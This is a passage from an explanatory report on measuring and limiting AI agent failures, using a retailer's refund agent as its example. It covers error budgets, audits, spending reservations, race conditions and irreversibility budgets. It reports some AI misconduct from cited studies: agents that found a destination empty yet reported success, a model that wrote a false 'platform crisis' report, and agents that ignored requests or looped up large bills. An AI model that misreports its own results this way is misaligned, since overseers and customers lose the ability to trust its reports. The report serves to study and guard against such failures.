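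Gupta also concludes that rate limits, where a service refuses requests that come too fast, are the most damaging type of fault. But each type had only 80 runs. Agents completed 79 with timeouts and 75 with rate limits, so the ranking depends on only a few runs.

Retrying a payment is riskier than retrying a lookup. If the first refund went through but the confirmation got lost, a retry pays the customer twice unless the payment service recognises the repeated request. Each failed attempt also stays in the text the model reads next. Telukunta and colleagues warn that this can cause many more retries, and they recommend trimming that text.

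When a wrong action has taken effect, a compensating action may offset it. The retailer can cancel a replacement parcel that hasn't left the warehouse, but it can't unsend an email. An error that has been compensated for still counts against the error budget, because otherwise the agent would look more reliable the more often staff corrected its errors.

All these mechanisms can fail without anyone noticing, so engineers test them by causing failures on purpose (fault injection). Telukunta and colleagues suggest shutting down agents mid-task and feeding them corrupted tool responses. Wu breaks each rule to see whether the matching check fires. One new check's failure to fire revealed that 67 existing checks had been running an empty instruction for months and passing every time.

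### Who decides that a decision was wrong?

Software can't count wrong refunds the way it counts a web server's error codes, and complaints are a poor substitute. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund may complain, but one who wrongly receives $150 probably won't. A retailer that relied on complaints would mostly count unfair refusals, so it could lower its measured error rate by approving every refund request.

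Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, compared several ways of judging success. They asked seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Llama 3.3 70B, to copy a file to another site in a live storage network within 30 seconds. Separate software checked the destination every three seconds. The file arrived on time in 33 of the 56 trials without artificial faults.

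| Who or what judged success | Late or missing files accepted, of 23 | Timely files not accepted, of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 21 | 9 |
| Monitoring of calls and service health | 14 | 1 |
| A language model reading the transcript | 0 | 20 |
| One look at the destination when the agent reported | 1 | 0 |

The agents' own reports were close to worthless as a measure of failure. In six trials the agent checked the destination, found nothing there and reported success anyway. The language model that read the transcripts avoided this mistake by rejecting most of the good work as well. Some of those rejections were replies that the researchers' software couldn't parse. The model accepted none of the 40 successful file deletions.

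Orzechowski and colleagues then let the separate checker decide when a task was finished. It accepted 109 of 112 copying tasks, some only after recovery, and later observations contradicted none of those decisions. Knowing the real outcome also helped the system choose how to recover. In the trials without artificial faults, 29 first attempts failed. Sixteen recovered when the system called the agent again, and 13 when it waited and looked again. Enforcing the check added 5% to 17% to the cost of model use for the two Claude models, the ones whose charges the team could measure.

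They regard their contracts as a kind of service-level agreement in which the agent, as a user of the service, must deliver the result. Their method works because a computer can check whether a file of the right size has arrived. The retailer could check in the same way that a refund reached the customer's card, but a person has to read the case to decide whether she deserved it, because no database records that.

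### What an audit can establish

Suppose staff audit 500 of the month's 10,000 decisions, chosen at random, and find eight wrong. The estimated error rate is 1.6%, or 160 errors for the month, which would miss the agent's 99% target. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 3.1%, so the month could plausibly have had anywhere from 81 to 313 errors, and the audit can't show whether the agent met the target. Applying the retailer's schedule, which changes the agent's powers at 50, 75 and 100 errors, requires a far more exact count.

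Even if reviewers find no errors in *n* independent cases, the upper 95% bound on the error rate is still about 3/*n*. Zero errors in 300 audited cases therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 1%, which is the target. Orzechowski and colleagues found no false acceptances among their 109 accepted tasks but, using a slightly more cautious method, could say only that the rate of false acceptances was below 3.4%.

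Auditing more decisions narrows the interval slowly. If the agent's true error rate is 0.8%, the retailer would have to audit about 4,300 of the month's decisions before the whole interval fell below 1%. At three minutes each, the audits would take 215 hours, over 40% of the time needed to approve every refund by hand.

Auditors make mistakes too, and their mistakes matter most when real errors are rare. Suppose 1% of decisions are wrong, and auditors catch 90% of those but also mark 1% of the correct ones as wrong. They will report an error rate of 1.9%, and more than half of the decisions they report as errors will be correct. Having a second reviewer check every reported error would remove most of this bias, and would take little work because few errors are reported.

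The retailer can still use the error budget if it acts only on clear evidence. It could restrict the agent when the whole confidence interval for the error rate lies above 1%, extend its powers when the whole interval lies below 1%, and otherwise leave them unchanged. With 500 audits, ten or more errors would justify restricting the agent, and only zero errors would justify extending its powers, so eight errors would change nothing. This approach responds more slowly than the formula's smooth adjustment, but it stops the agent's powers from rising and falling with chance variation between samples.

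### Failures that never reach the count

An unnoticed error doesn't count against the error budget. Wu's study covers 22 incidents over eight weeks of 2026 in a single AI assistant. The assistant ran about 40 scheduled jobs, mainly on the model Qwen3-235B, and sent the results to one person. It had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks, but in every incident all the automated indicators showed a healthy system while something was failing.

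The silences lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In the shortest, the agent wrote notes in a file that happened to control the system's status messages. It then answered every message from the user with a status code, which another program removed before delivery, so the user received nothing. In the longest, backups failed because the operating system was denying access to the disk. The diagnostic tools were also denied access, and their empty results looked normal.

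Language models can turn an error into a plausible but false report, which older software rarely did. In one case, a badly encoded character caused a request to fail, and the error messages ended up among the notes that the assistant was supposed to summarise. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had not happened, and the system sent it out as an ordinary report. Software that counts failed requests would have recorded this as a successful delivery.

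A person found about 70% of these silent failures by reading the output and thinking it looked wrong. Wu set aside 30 minutes a week for this reading. Wu also reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand would have fully caught none of them. The checks added afterwards would prevent 13 of them from happening again.

Wu selected incidents that the automated checks had missed, so the study can't show how many failures those checks caught. Wu also built the system and classified its failures with help from Claude, without independent reviewers. But the examples are detailed, and they show that an agent may have used little of its error budget either because it is reliable or because the checks missed its errors.

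### What repeated tests show

The retailer can learn something about the agent's reliability before launch by running the same tasks several times under varied conditions. Gupta reworded tasks with synonyms, irrelevant details and corrections halfway through. Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1%, which is an increase from 5 failures in 160 runs to 19. GPT-4o's success rate fell to a similar level, and the model cost 82 times as much. If the retailer set its error budget using neatly worded test cases, ordinary customers might exhaust it in about a week.

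Gupta advises companies to expect 70% to 80% success in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark. The evidence is twenty simulated tasks with two runs per setting, which is too little to support such a general rule, and both models tested are now old.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a broader and more recent test on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The latest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent attempted 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. The team excluded another 24 τ-bench tasks because they had known errors. The team also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

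They measured reliability with 12 metrics, of which outcome consistency is the closest to the retailer's problem. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent completes a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so the score is of little use without the agent's accuracy.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the customer service tasks and hardly any on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures well, but some still did worse when a request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

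The *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 on Princeton HAL's public results site lists 79.5% accuracy and 0.84 consistency on one benchmark, and 62.8% and 0.61 on the other. An agent that was right 79.5% of the time would make 68 errors a day at the retailer and use up its error budget on the second day. This shows how far a good benchmark score can be from a 99% objective, but it isn't a forecast, because refund decisions may well be easier than benchmark tasks.

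Orzechowski and colleagues tested some newer models. In the copying task without artificial faults or enforced checks, Claude Sonnet 5 met the deadline in five of eight runs, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 met it in all eight. Eight runs each are too few to rank the two, but the results give no sign that newer models have removed the problem.

Consistency also affects what the retailer should do about errors. If an agent with a 1% error rate fails at random, running each case twice and escalating disagreements would catch most errors. If it always fails on the same 1% of cases, such as returned gifts, a second run would repeat the mistake, so staff should take over the whole category. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports consistent failures like these in company tasks. Toloka sells data and testing services to AI developers, so it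 has an interest in the finding.

It would be better still if the agent could identify the cases it was likely to get wrong and escalate only those. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models are better calibrated, meaning that when they report 80% confidence, they are right closer to 80% of the time. But an agent that reported 99% confidence in every decision and was right 99% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, and staff still couldn't use its confidence to choose which cases to check. Models' ability to tell likely failures from likely successes has generally improved on the customer service tasks but not on GAIA.

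### Copies that fail together

The retailer's 40 copies use the same model and instructions, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the retailer extends its returns period from 30 days to 60, but every copy keeps refusing claims made after day 30. If this affects 150 customers before anyone notices, a single misunderstanding has used up one and a half months' error budget. The audit formula also assumes that errors occur independently, so it understates the uncertainty when they come in clusters.

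Web services also have clustered failures, called outages. An outage is usually easy to notice because it produces thousands of error codes, but 150 polite refusals from an agent look like normal work.

Telukunta and colleagues suggest using different underlying models for critical tasks, so that one model's weakness doesn't affect every decision. This may help less than they hope, because Toloka reports that models from rival companies fail the same tasks in the same way. They also recommend giving a new version to a small group of agents first and reverting automatically if it does badly. Two of the 40 copies would make about 230 decisions in two weeks, few enough for staff to check them all. At a 3% error rate, staff would expect to find seven errors, compared with the two or three the target allows. Such a trial protects against a bad update but not against a change in the outside world,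 which would affect all 40 copies at once.

### Errors that should not share a total

Telukunta and colleagues count invented actions, policy breaches and cost overruns against the same error budget. If the refund agent were allowed 100 errors a month, it would use them all up by spending $2.05 instead of $2.00 on model use in 99 cases, a total overspend of $4.95, and emailing one customer's address to a stranger. If it sent 60 such emails the next month and made no other errors, it would still have 40 errors left.

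Weighting the errors helps only a little. Rabanser and colleagues give violations a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to severity, so four minor violations count as much as one severe one. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. This problem is particularly relevant to refunds, because wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in the customer service tests, according to Princeton HAL's *Key Findings*.

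Separate objectives work better. Telukunta and colleagues move in this direction when they recommend a dashboard that breaks the error budget down by type of violation. The retailer could divide its 100 errors like this:

| Event | Allowed per month | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision on a claim up to $100 | 95 in 9,000 | Reduce autonomy by the schedule |
| Wrong decision on a claim above $100 | 5 in 1,000 | Staff take over these claims |
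| Customer's data sent to the wrong person | 0 | Block beforehand; halt the agent if one gets through |
| Model use above $2.00 | Not counted as an error | A spending budget stops the run |

The audits can follow the same division. Suppose staff spend 300 of their 500 audits on claims above $100 and find six errors, then find two in the other 200. The error rate for large claims is 2%, with an interval of 0.9% to 4.3%. Even the low end is above the 0.5% allowed, so staff should take over these claims. Eight errors in a random sample of 500 would not have justified any action. The drawback is a less precise estimate for small claims, with an interval of 0.3% to 3.6%. The retailer must also weight the two groups by their real size when it estimates the total, which gives about 110 errors rather than the 160 implied by eight in 500.

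No affordable audit can confirm that an agent has met an error allowance of zero. If 100 of a month's 10,000 decisions led to misdirected emails, an audit of 300 cases would still miss all of them about one time in 20. If only five did, it would miss them all most of the time. The retailer therefore has to make such errors impossible rather than measure them afterwards, for example by letting the agent send email only to the address on the order.

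## How can spending limits stop an agent before it overspends?

Software can prevent overspending more easily than it can prevent a wrong decision, because it can compare an amount with a limit before an agent acts. The check requires the next action's maximum cost and the amount every other agent has already drawn from the same limit.

### Running costs and payments

The retailer limits model use to $2.00 per case and refunds to $20,000 a day. It needs a separate total for each, because a case that uses $0.05 of model time can lead to a $200 refund.

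Refunds and model calls are also uncertain in different ways. The retailer knows the amount of a refund before paying it, so the only uncertainty is whether the payment went through. The price of a model call depends on how much the model writes, which nobody knows until it has finished.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) keeps a separate balance for each resource and forbids exchanges between balances unless somebody has authorised a conversion. Under this rule, the refund agent could not spend its unused model budget on refunds.

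When an agent pays with somebody else's money, the payee may want proof that the owner agreed. A payment mandate, which is a signed statement of what the agent may buy, can provide that proof. Suppose a customer sends her own agent to replace running shoes that never arrived. She signs a mandate for a pair in size 39, costing at most $120, before Friday. The agent finds a pair for $95. If she is at her phone, she can sign a second mandate for that exact pair and price. Otherwise, the shop checks the purchase against the first mandate. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses mandates of this kind.

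A mandate helps settle a later dispute, because the shop and the card company can check what she agreed to. But the agent can show the same mandate to three shops. If all three accept it, she may pay up to $360 for three pairs of shoes. Somebody who sees all the payments, such as her card company, has to count the purchases made under each mandate. Zhu and Wang point out a similar gap in AIP, a scheme for agents' identities and permissions. Its tokens can carry a dollar ceiling, but other software has to add up what the agents spend.

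The mandate also doesn't cover running costs. Her agent could stay within the $120 and still spend $4 on model time to find a pair that is $3 cheaper.

### The catalogue of 63 incidents

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed incidents of overspending on model use between 2023 and April 2026. The most expensive cost one user about $2,150. In another, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, got stuck in a loop while condensing its history and cost a user $235 in four days.

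Khan began with open-source agent projects on GitHub with at least 1,000 stars. He kept 21 that either offered a limit on cost or tokens, or had a complaint about runaway spending in an issue title. He then searched their issue pages for terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway". He kept 110 of the 167 candidates and sorted them into the 63 incidents, 28 cases where a maintainer acknowledged a missing or broken limit, 14 requests for a limit, and 5 borderline cases.

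His breakdown by type of failure covers all 110 entries, not just the 63 incidents:

| What went wrong | Entries |
|---|---|
| The agent or its software kept retrying | 27 |
| The operator couldn't see the true cost | 22 |
| The text sent to the model kept growing | 13 |
| Stored data multiplied the cost | 13 |
| The software had no overall spending limit | 12 |
| Several agents spent at once or passed work around | 11 |
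| The software silently ignored a setting | 6 |
| Images or other media multiplied the cost | 6 |

These counts are rough. When a second person sorted the entries into the same eight types, agreement was only 0.44 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many entries fit two types, such as a retry loop that kept running because the software ignored the setting meant to stop it. Khan calls the types exploratory, and also writes elsewhere in the paper that no second person checked them, which contradicts the 0.44 figure.

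The paper's better-known agreement figure, 0.837, measures how closely the two raters agreed when labelling each entry as a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's statement or a feature request. By those labels, the catalogue contains 82 bugs. The figure of 63 comes from a separate sorting that the agreement study did not score, so the high agreement doesn't directly support it.

The catalogue shows that overspending has happened repeatedly in projects built by different people. It cannot show how common overspending is, because Khan chose some projects for having complaints about it, searched for more complaints, and had no count of the runs that went well. He also looked at 20 popular projects without filtering them by keyword and found relevant issues in 12, so the problem is less likely to be peculiar to his original sample. But a project with one complaint in a million runs would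 count the same as one with a complaint every day. Only one person labelled the entries, and he had read just the title and first comment of most of them.

Khan reports finding no case where a limit prevented an overrun before any user had paid for it. We can learn little from this, since users have no reason to file a complaint when a limit works.

### Alerts, checks and reservations

An alert tells a person about the spending but does not stop it. An agent that spends $0.10 every ten seconds uses $36 an hour. If an alert arrives at midnight and nobody responds until eight in the morning, the agent spends another $288 of the retailer's money. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with the example of a team whose agents had neither limits nor cost monitoring. Two of the agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. Ye and Tan take the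 story from another publication and don't name the team.

A check after each call can stop an agent without waiting for a person, but by then the last call has already cost money. If the refund agent has spent $1.95 and its next call costs $0.30, the check stops it at $2.25. If ten such calls are running at once, the agent stops at $4.95.

A reservation sets aside the highest possible cost of a call before the agent makes it. If the remaining money can't cover that amount, the software refuses the call and the retailer pays nothing for it.

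Khan compared these approaches on a task that made an agent retry repeatedly, using Claude Sonnet 4 and a two-cent limit. His reservation system stayed within the limit in all 30 runs, while five other arrangements exceeded it in all 30. The comparison is less impressive than it looks because three of the five limited only the number of steps or turns, so they could not enforce the two-cent limit. The other two tracked money but checked it after each call, and they overspent for the reason just described.

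The number of runs is also misleading. Khan set the models' randomness to zero, so each set of 30 was close to one run repeated 30 times, as he acknowledges. His stronger evidence for reservations comes from 160 runs on two models at several levels of randomness. None overspent, and the system never refused a call it should have allowed.

Step limits are useful against endless loops, but they are a poor substitute for a spending limit because some steps cost far more than others. In another of Khan's tests, agents with step limits spent about 14 times the permitted amount on an Anthropic model.

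### How $2.00 moves through a refund case

The refund agent starts a case with $2.00 for model use. It gives $0.50 to the delivery checker and keeps $1.50. Then it prepares a model call.

The software calculates the highest possible cost from the size of the input, a limit on the output and the provider's prices. Suppose input costs $2 per million tokens and output costs $10 per million. The software estimates that the input is at most 50,000 tokens, which would cost $0.10. It sets a limit of 20,000 output tokens with the provider, which would cost at most $0.20. It therefore reserves $0.30.

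The input turns out to be 25,000 tokens and the model writes 5,000, so the input and output each cost $0.05. In the last step, called settlement, the software records $0.10 as spent and returns the other $0.20.

| Step | Refund agent can spend | Reserved | Spent | Delivery checker can spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case begins | $2.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| Agent funds the checker | $1.50 | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.50 |
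| Agent reserves for a call | $1.20 | $0.30 | $0.00 | $0.50 |
| Call settles | $1.40 | $0.00 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

Every row adds up to $2.00, so the retailer can easily find mistakes by checking the totals. If a row adds up to $2.20, the software has either returned money that somebody had already spent or counted the same money twice.

### Two helpers and one balance

Suppose the delivery checker starts two helpers, one to read the courier's records and one to examine the customer's photographs. Both check the shared balance, find $0.50, and each make a call costing $0.50, so together they spend $1.00. Each helper checked the limit, but the balance changed between the check and the payment, a problem programmers call a race condition.

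There are three common ways to prevent it:

- **Splitting.** The checker gives each helper $0.25 before they start. They no longer share a balance, so they can't spend the same money. The drawback is that one may run out while the other has money left.
- **Locking.** The helpers share the $0.50, but only one at a time may check the balance and reserve from it. The second then sees what the first has left. The lock needs to cover only the reservation, so both calls can still run at the same time if there is enough money for both.
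- **Single-use budget objects.** The program represents the money as an object that it can spend or split but not copy. Once the checker has split its $0.50 object into two, the original no longer exists. In Rust, a programming language with strict rules about ownership, the compiler rejects code that tries to use the original again.

Khan tested all three with Claude Haiku 4.5. In each version, three sub-agents each tried to make one call. A call cost $0.00023 in every version in the table except the last, so three calls would cost $0.00069, just above the usual limit of $0.0006. The last version used a much shorter prompt that cost $0.00001 per call, so it would have stayed within the limit even without a lock.

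| Version | Limit | Runs that overspent | Calls allowed per run, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared balance, no lock (Python) | $0.0006 | 30 of 30 | 3 |
| Shared balance with a lock (Python) | $0.0006 | 0 of 30 | 1 |
| Single-use objects, split in advance (Rust) | $0.0006 | 0 of 30 | 0 |
| Single-use objects, split in advance (Rust) | $0.0010 | 0 of 30 | 3 |
| Shared balance with a lock (Rust) | $0.0006 | 0 of 30 | 1 |

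The third version avoided overspending by refusing every call. It refused them because each sub-agent had $0.0002 to spend, less than the estimated maximum of $0.00031 per call. With a larger limit, the same design allowed all three calls and stayed within the limit. Overspending counts alone would be a bad way to choose between these systems, since a system that makes no calls would also score 0 of 30.

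Khan again ran the model without randomness, and he set the limit low enough that the unsafe version's three calls would exceed it. The experiment therefore shows how the failure happens but doesn't measure how often it happens in practice. The Python results show that an ordinary lock works as well as a single-use object if the programmer remembers to use the lock, but with the object, the unsafe version won't compile.

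For a single agent making one call at a time, a four-line Python counter using the same cost estimates prevented overspending as well as Khan's Rust library did. Most of the projects in his catalogue use Python, so a counter with a lock is more practical for them.

### Dividing an allowance among sub-agents

Ye and Tan state the general rule for delegation as a conservation law. If an agent has an allowance *B* and divides it into *n* parts, then

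*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ ≤ *B*

The parts include whatever the agent keeps for itself, so $1.50 + $0.50 ≤ $2.00. The same rule applies one level down, where the delivery checker can't give its helpers more than $0.50 in total. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10% to 15% for coordination and surprises, and returning unspent money to a common pool when a sub-agent finishes.

The rule differs from the attenuation of permissions described earlier because a dollar spent by one sub-agent is no longer available to another, whereas two sub-agents can both have permission to view order 4471 without conflict.

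Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 research topics. Three agents, a researcher, an analyst and a report writer, shared an allowance of 100,000 tokens. The system recorded no violations of the conservation law, yet in one run an agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. The experiment applied the law to the allowances handed out, not to the tokens used, so a program that refuses to hand out more than it has should never record a violation.

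The agent exceeded its limit because the monitor checked its usage after each action. Ye and Tan acknowledge that such a monitor can't stop a single expensive call from exceeding the limit. Their software can also be set up to refuse calls before they run. In Khan's test of this setup with a two-cent limit, the software allowed one call, refused the second and did not overspend.

### When a reply goes missing

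The conservation rule is simple to enforce when one program holds every balance. But the retailer's 40 copies run on several machines, and any of the machines or the connections between them can fail.

Zhu and Wang describe a failure that could occur at the retailer after the copies have paid $19,600 of the $20,000 limit. The system splits the remaining $400 equally between two copies. Copy B pays a $200 refund. Copy A sends its own $200 refund to the payment service, but the reply gets lost. After 30 seconds, the controlling program treats A's payment as failed and makes the $200 available again, and B uses it for another refund. Then A's delayed payment goes through. The retailer has now paid $20,200, although every step appeared to follow the conservation rule given the information the program had.

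Waiting longer before returning the money would make this rarer but not impossible, because the sender can't tell a slow payment from a failed one. Giving each refund an identifier, so that the payment service can detect repeated requests, wouldn't prevent it either. B's second refund is a different refund with its own identifier, so the service would not reject it as a repeat.

Zhu and Wang propose keeping the $200 reserved until the payment service confirms either that it has paid, or that it has not paid and will refuse the request if it arrives later. The service must promise to refuse because the request might still be on its way. If the service never confirms either, the money stays unavailable for good. The retailer may then pay out less than its limit allows, and some customers with valid claims will have to wait until the next day.

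A network partition, in which two groups of machines keep running but can't communicate, can also cause overspending. If $200 remained when the connection failed, each group may pay out $200. Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol can let both groups keep spending from a shared balance without this risk. The retailer has to divide the money before the connection fails, perhaps giving $10,000 to each group of 20 copies. On an ordinary day, neither group would run out, since each would pay out about $6,650 even if every claim ended in an average refund. On a day when most claims reached one group, that group could run out while the other still had plenty.

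The protocol is supported by mathematical proofs, automated checks of small models and tests that deliberately crashed two programs sharing a database, but it has not been tried in production. The proofs assume that every payment passes through a gateway that recognises repeated requests, rejects outdated ones and reports the full charge. The retailer would need to check that its payment provider does all three before relying on the protocol.

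### Estimates that are too high or too low

A reservation has to be at least as large as the eventual cost, so cautious estimates are usually too high. Khan's default method, which estimates tokens from the length of the text and adds a safety margin, reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average. The median was 2.5 times, so a minority of calls with very high estimates raised the average.

If the delivery checker's calls cost $0.10 each and the software reserved 6.2 times that, it would need $0.62 for the first call. The checker's $0.50 allowance would pay for five calls, but the software would block even the first one, which is a false denial.

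Over-reservation matters less when an agent makes one call at a time, because the excess comes back before the next call. If the refund agent has $1.50 and reserves $0.30 for each call that actually costs $0.10, it can make 13 calls in a row and finish with $0.20 it can't use. But it can run only five calls at once. In a small trial with Rig, an agent framework written in Rust, Khan's system completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18. It spent $0.0404 of the $0.05 limit, leaving about a fifth unused.

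In Khan's tests, counting the tokens exactly before each call brought reservations down to between 1.0 and 1.1 times the actual cost, but added roughly one to two seconds per call. An estimator that learned from earlier calls added no delay, but its median reservation was 2.1 times the actual cost. For refund decisions, having fewer false denials justifies an extra second, but a customer in a live chat might notice the delay if the agent makes 13 calls.

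Reasoning models cause the opposite problem. They write intermediate reasoning before their answer, and the provider charges for it even when the customer never sees it. Khan puts the hidden part at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer. At $10 per million tokens, a 500-token answer costs half a cent, but 25,000 hidden tokens would add $0.25, half of the delivery checker's allowance. Khan excludes reasoning models from his guarantee because the output ceiling he relies on may not cover the hidden tokens. This is a large exclusion, since many of the leading models now work this way. Where the provider offers its own limit on reasoning, he recommends using it and adding that amount to each reservation.

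Settlement can also be inaccurate, because the software relies on the provider to report what each call used. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of the true usage, and 666 of 1,000 sessions overspent, by an average of 14% across all the sessions. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session overspent, by an average of 138%. Comparing the records with the actual bill after every three calls reduced that excess to 23%. Reports can also be wrong by accident, since the final message with the token count may never arrive if the program cancels a response partway through.

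### Should an agent know how much is left?

A limit that the agent doesn't know about can stop it in the middle of a sentence. If the agent can see that it has $0.40 left, it can choose a shorter search or finish with the evidence it has. Ye and Tan put a continually updated line in the model's input showing how much the agent has used and its total limit.

Earlier work found that asking models to keep within a token allowance cut their token use by 68%, with less than 5% loss of accuracy, but that models often exceeded tight allowances. Displaying a balance can improve an agent's planning, but like Lemkin's code freeze, it is a request that the agent can ignore, so it can't replace a limit that other software enforces.

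Ye and Tan's most striking result comes from an experiment that combined the two. One agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. They ran each problem once with limits and once with fewer restrictions:

| | With limits | With fewer restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | 50,000 | None |
| Rounds of revision | At most 3 | At most 6 |
| Agents saw their remaining allowance | Yes | No |
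| Average tokens used | 3,461 | 34,606 |
| Problems solved | 37 (52.9%) | 42 (60.0%) |

Runs with limits used 90% fewer tokens, but the 50,000-token limit itself can't have caused the reduction. The published variance is so small that no limited run can have used more than about 30,000 tokens. The reduction must have come from allowing fewer rounds, telling the agents about their allowance, or some other difference in the set-up. The experiment changed these together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

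The limited agents also solved five fewer problems. Ye and Tan report that this difference is not statistically significant, so chance could explain it, but the limits may still have reduced performance. Even after allowing for the failures, the limited agents used about 6,500 tokens per solved problem, compared with about 58,000 for the others.

In another test, Ye and Tan gave a model 50 logic puzzles. With 90 seconds and moderate reasoning, it solved 43 and ran out of time on 5. With 30 seconds and no extended reasoning, it solved 35 and ran out of time on 13. It solved 8 fewer puzzles and timed out on 8 more, so the shorter deadline may account for the whole loss.

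Telling the refund agent its allowance also creates a risk that these experiments did not measure. With $0.15 left, the agent might skip the courier check and guess, which would save the retailer a few cents of model use but perhaps make it pay a $150 refund that it didn't owe. The agent should be free to choose cheaper ways of working, but separate software should refuse any refund that lacks the required check, however little of the allowance is left. If the agent can't afford the check, it should escalate the case.

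### Running out of money halfway

A hard limit can stop an agent after it has spent $2.00 of the retailer's money but before it has reached a decision. The next agent or a member of staff then has to start again unless the first agent saved its findings.

Bhardwaj and colleagues deal with this by reserving part of the limit for a handoff note. A run with a ten-minute limit and a one-minute reserve stops ordinary work after nine minutes, and the agent writes the note in the last minute. The software that checks the agent's work can still run past the limit, however, and the released version allows that check as much time as the whole run. A ten-minute limit can therefore mean 20 minutes in the worst case, as the paper acknowledges.

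They also let the operator calculate the worst case before a run starts. If each step has a maximum number of attempts, and a failure may send work back to an earlier step at most *R* times in the whole run, then

maximum attempts = (1 + *R*) × (sum of the maximum attempts for all steps)

Suppose the refund agent may try twice to read the case, three times to check the delivery and twice to reach a decision. That allows at most seven attempts, or 14 if it may go back once. The limit on going back has to apply to the whole run. If each step had its own limit, two steps could keep sending work back to each other and renewing each other's attempts forever.

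Bhardwaj and colleagues prove their bounds for attempts and time, and the retailer can extend the calculation to money if it knows the most that an attempt can cost. If each attempt makes one call costing up to $0.30, 14 attempts could cost $4.20, so the retailer would know in advance that a difficult case might reach the $2.00 limit halfway through. If the retailer allowed only two attempts per step and no going back to earlier steps, the worst case would be six attempts costing $1.80, leaving $0.20 for a handoff.

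A useful handoff note for a refund case would contain the order number, the courier's answer, the evidence so far and the open question. An ordinary program can write most of it without a model call by copying these facts from the record of tool calls. This costs almost nothing and avoids relying on the agent's own account of what it did.

The worst time for a spending limit to stop an agent is between paying a refund and recording it, because whoever takes over may pay the refund again. The software should treat the payment, the record and the message to the customer as one sequence, and reserve enough of the agent's budget for all three before starting. If the budget runs out before the sequence starts, the customer waits for a member of staff. If it runs out during the sequence, the software should finish those steps and refuse any new work.

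## Can irreversible harm be limited with a budget too?

A limit on model use gives almost no protection against dangerous actions, because some of the most destructive ones are the cheapest. At the prices used above, a call with 2,000 tokens of input and a 50-token command to delete the customer table costs $0.0045, while the model call in the refund example cost 22 times as much.

The retailer's $20,000 daily ceiling on refunds works better because it counts money that leaves the company. But that total would not include a deleted table, a leaked address or a five-year supply contract. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes a wider measure: the loss that would remain after the company had tried everything to undo an action. An irreversibility budget limits how much of this loss a group of agents may risk on their principal's behalf.

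### From an action to a charge

The software that carries out an agent's requests has to classify each action before it happens. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler base the classification on the tool's identity, its signed specification and the address the request goes to. They ignore the agent's description of the action, because a hijacked agent could describe a final payment as refundable. If the software can't classify an action, it assumes the possible kind that uses the most of the budget.

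The charge is an estimate of the loss after recovery, set high enough that the real loss will rarely exceed it. In one example, a company's agents order supplies. The company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, but less than 48% in one case in 20. The software therefore charges 52% of the value, or $7,800 for a $15,000 order.

The software then checks every account the charge affects, such as those of the agent, its workflow and the whole company. The action may go ahead only if, in each account,

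charges for completed actions + charges reserved for pending actions + new charge ≤ limit

If every account has room for the charge, the software reserves it in all of them at once, much as it reserves money for a model call. It releases the reservation if the agent cancels the action or somebody reverses it. If any account lacks room, the software refuses the action or escalates it. Approved exceptions count against a separate allowance, so the records show that somebody accepted the extra risk.

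### Three refunds each

Suppose each of the retailer's 40 copies pays three $200 refunds in a day. Every individual check passes, but the refunds total $24,000. With a shared irreversibility budget of $20,000 and a charge of $200 per refund, the software allows 100 refunds and stops the other 20. Staff can review those 20 in an hour, and any they approve count as exceptions, up to $4,000 in all.

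So far, the irreversibility budget works like the ceiling on refunds, because the retailer rarely gets a card refund back. The two differ when some actions are easier to undo. Suppose the retailer pays in store credit, which it can cancel until the customer spends it, and expects to lose at most $100 of each $200 credit in 19 cases out of 20. The charges for 120 credits total $12,000, so all of them fit within the budget, while a ceiling on face value would still stop 20 of them.

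### Fifty purchasing agents

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested the idea in a simulation of a company with 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to spend up to $50,000 per order. The company tolerates $250,000 of unrecoverable loss in a trading day. The agents order independently until a supplier sends a price alert. For 50 of the day's 1,000 time steps, the alert makes each agent 100 times more likely to order. Each result comes from 300 runs.

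In one version, the software checked only the size of each order and how often each agent ordered. It approved every purchase, and the company's losses exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times that tolerance. With the irreversibility budget, losses never exceeded the tolerance and averaged 48% of it.

Local checks were enough with ten agents, but the overdraw grew to 9.7 times the limit with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. These figures are so large mostly because the researchers kept the tolerance at $250,000 while adding agents, and 20 times as many agents produced 20 times the overdraw. A company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably tolerate a larger loss.

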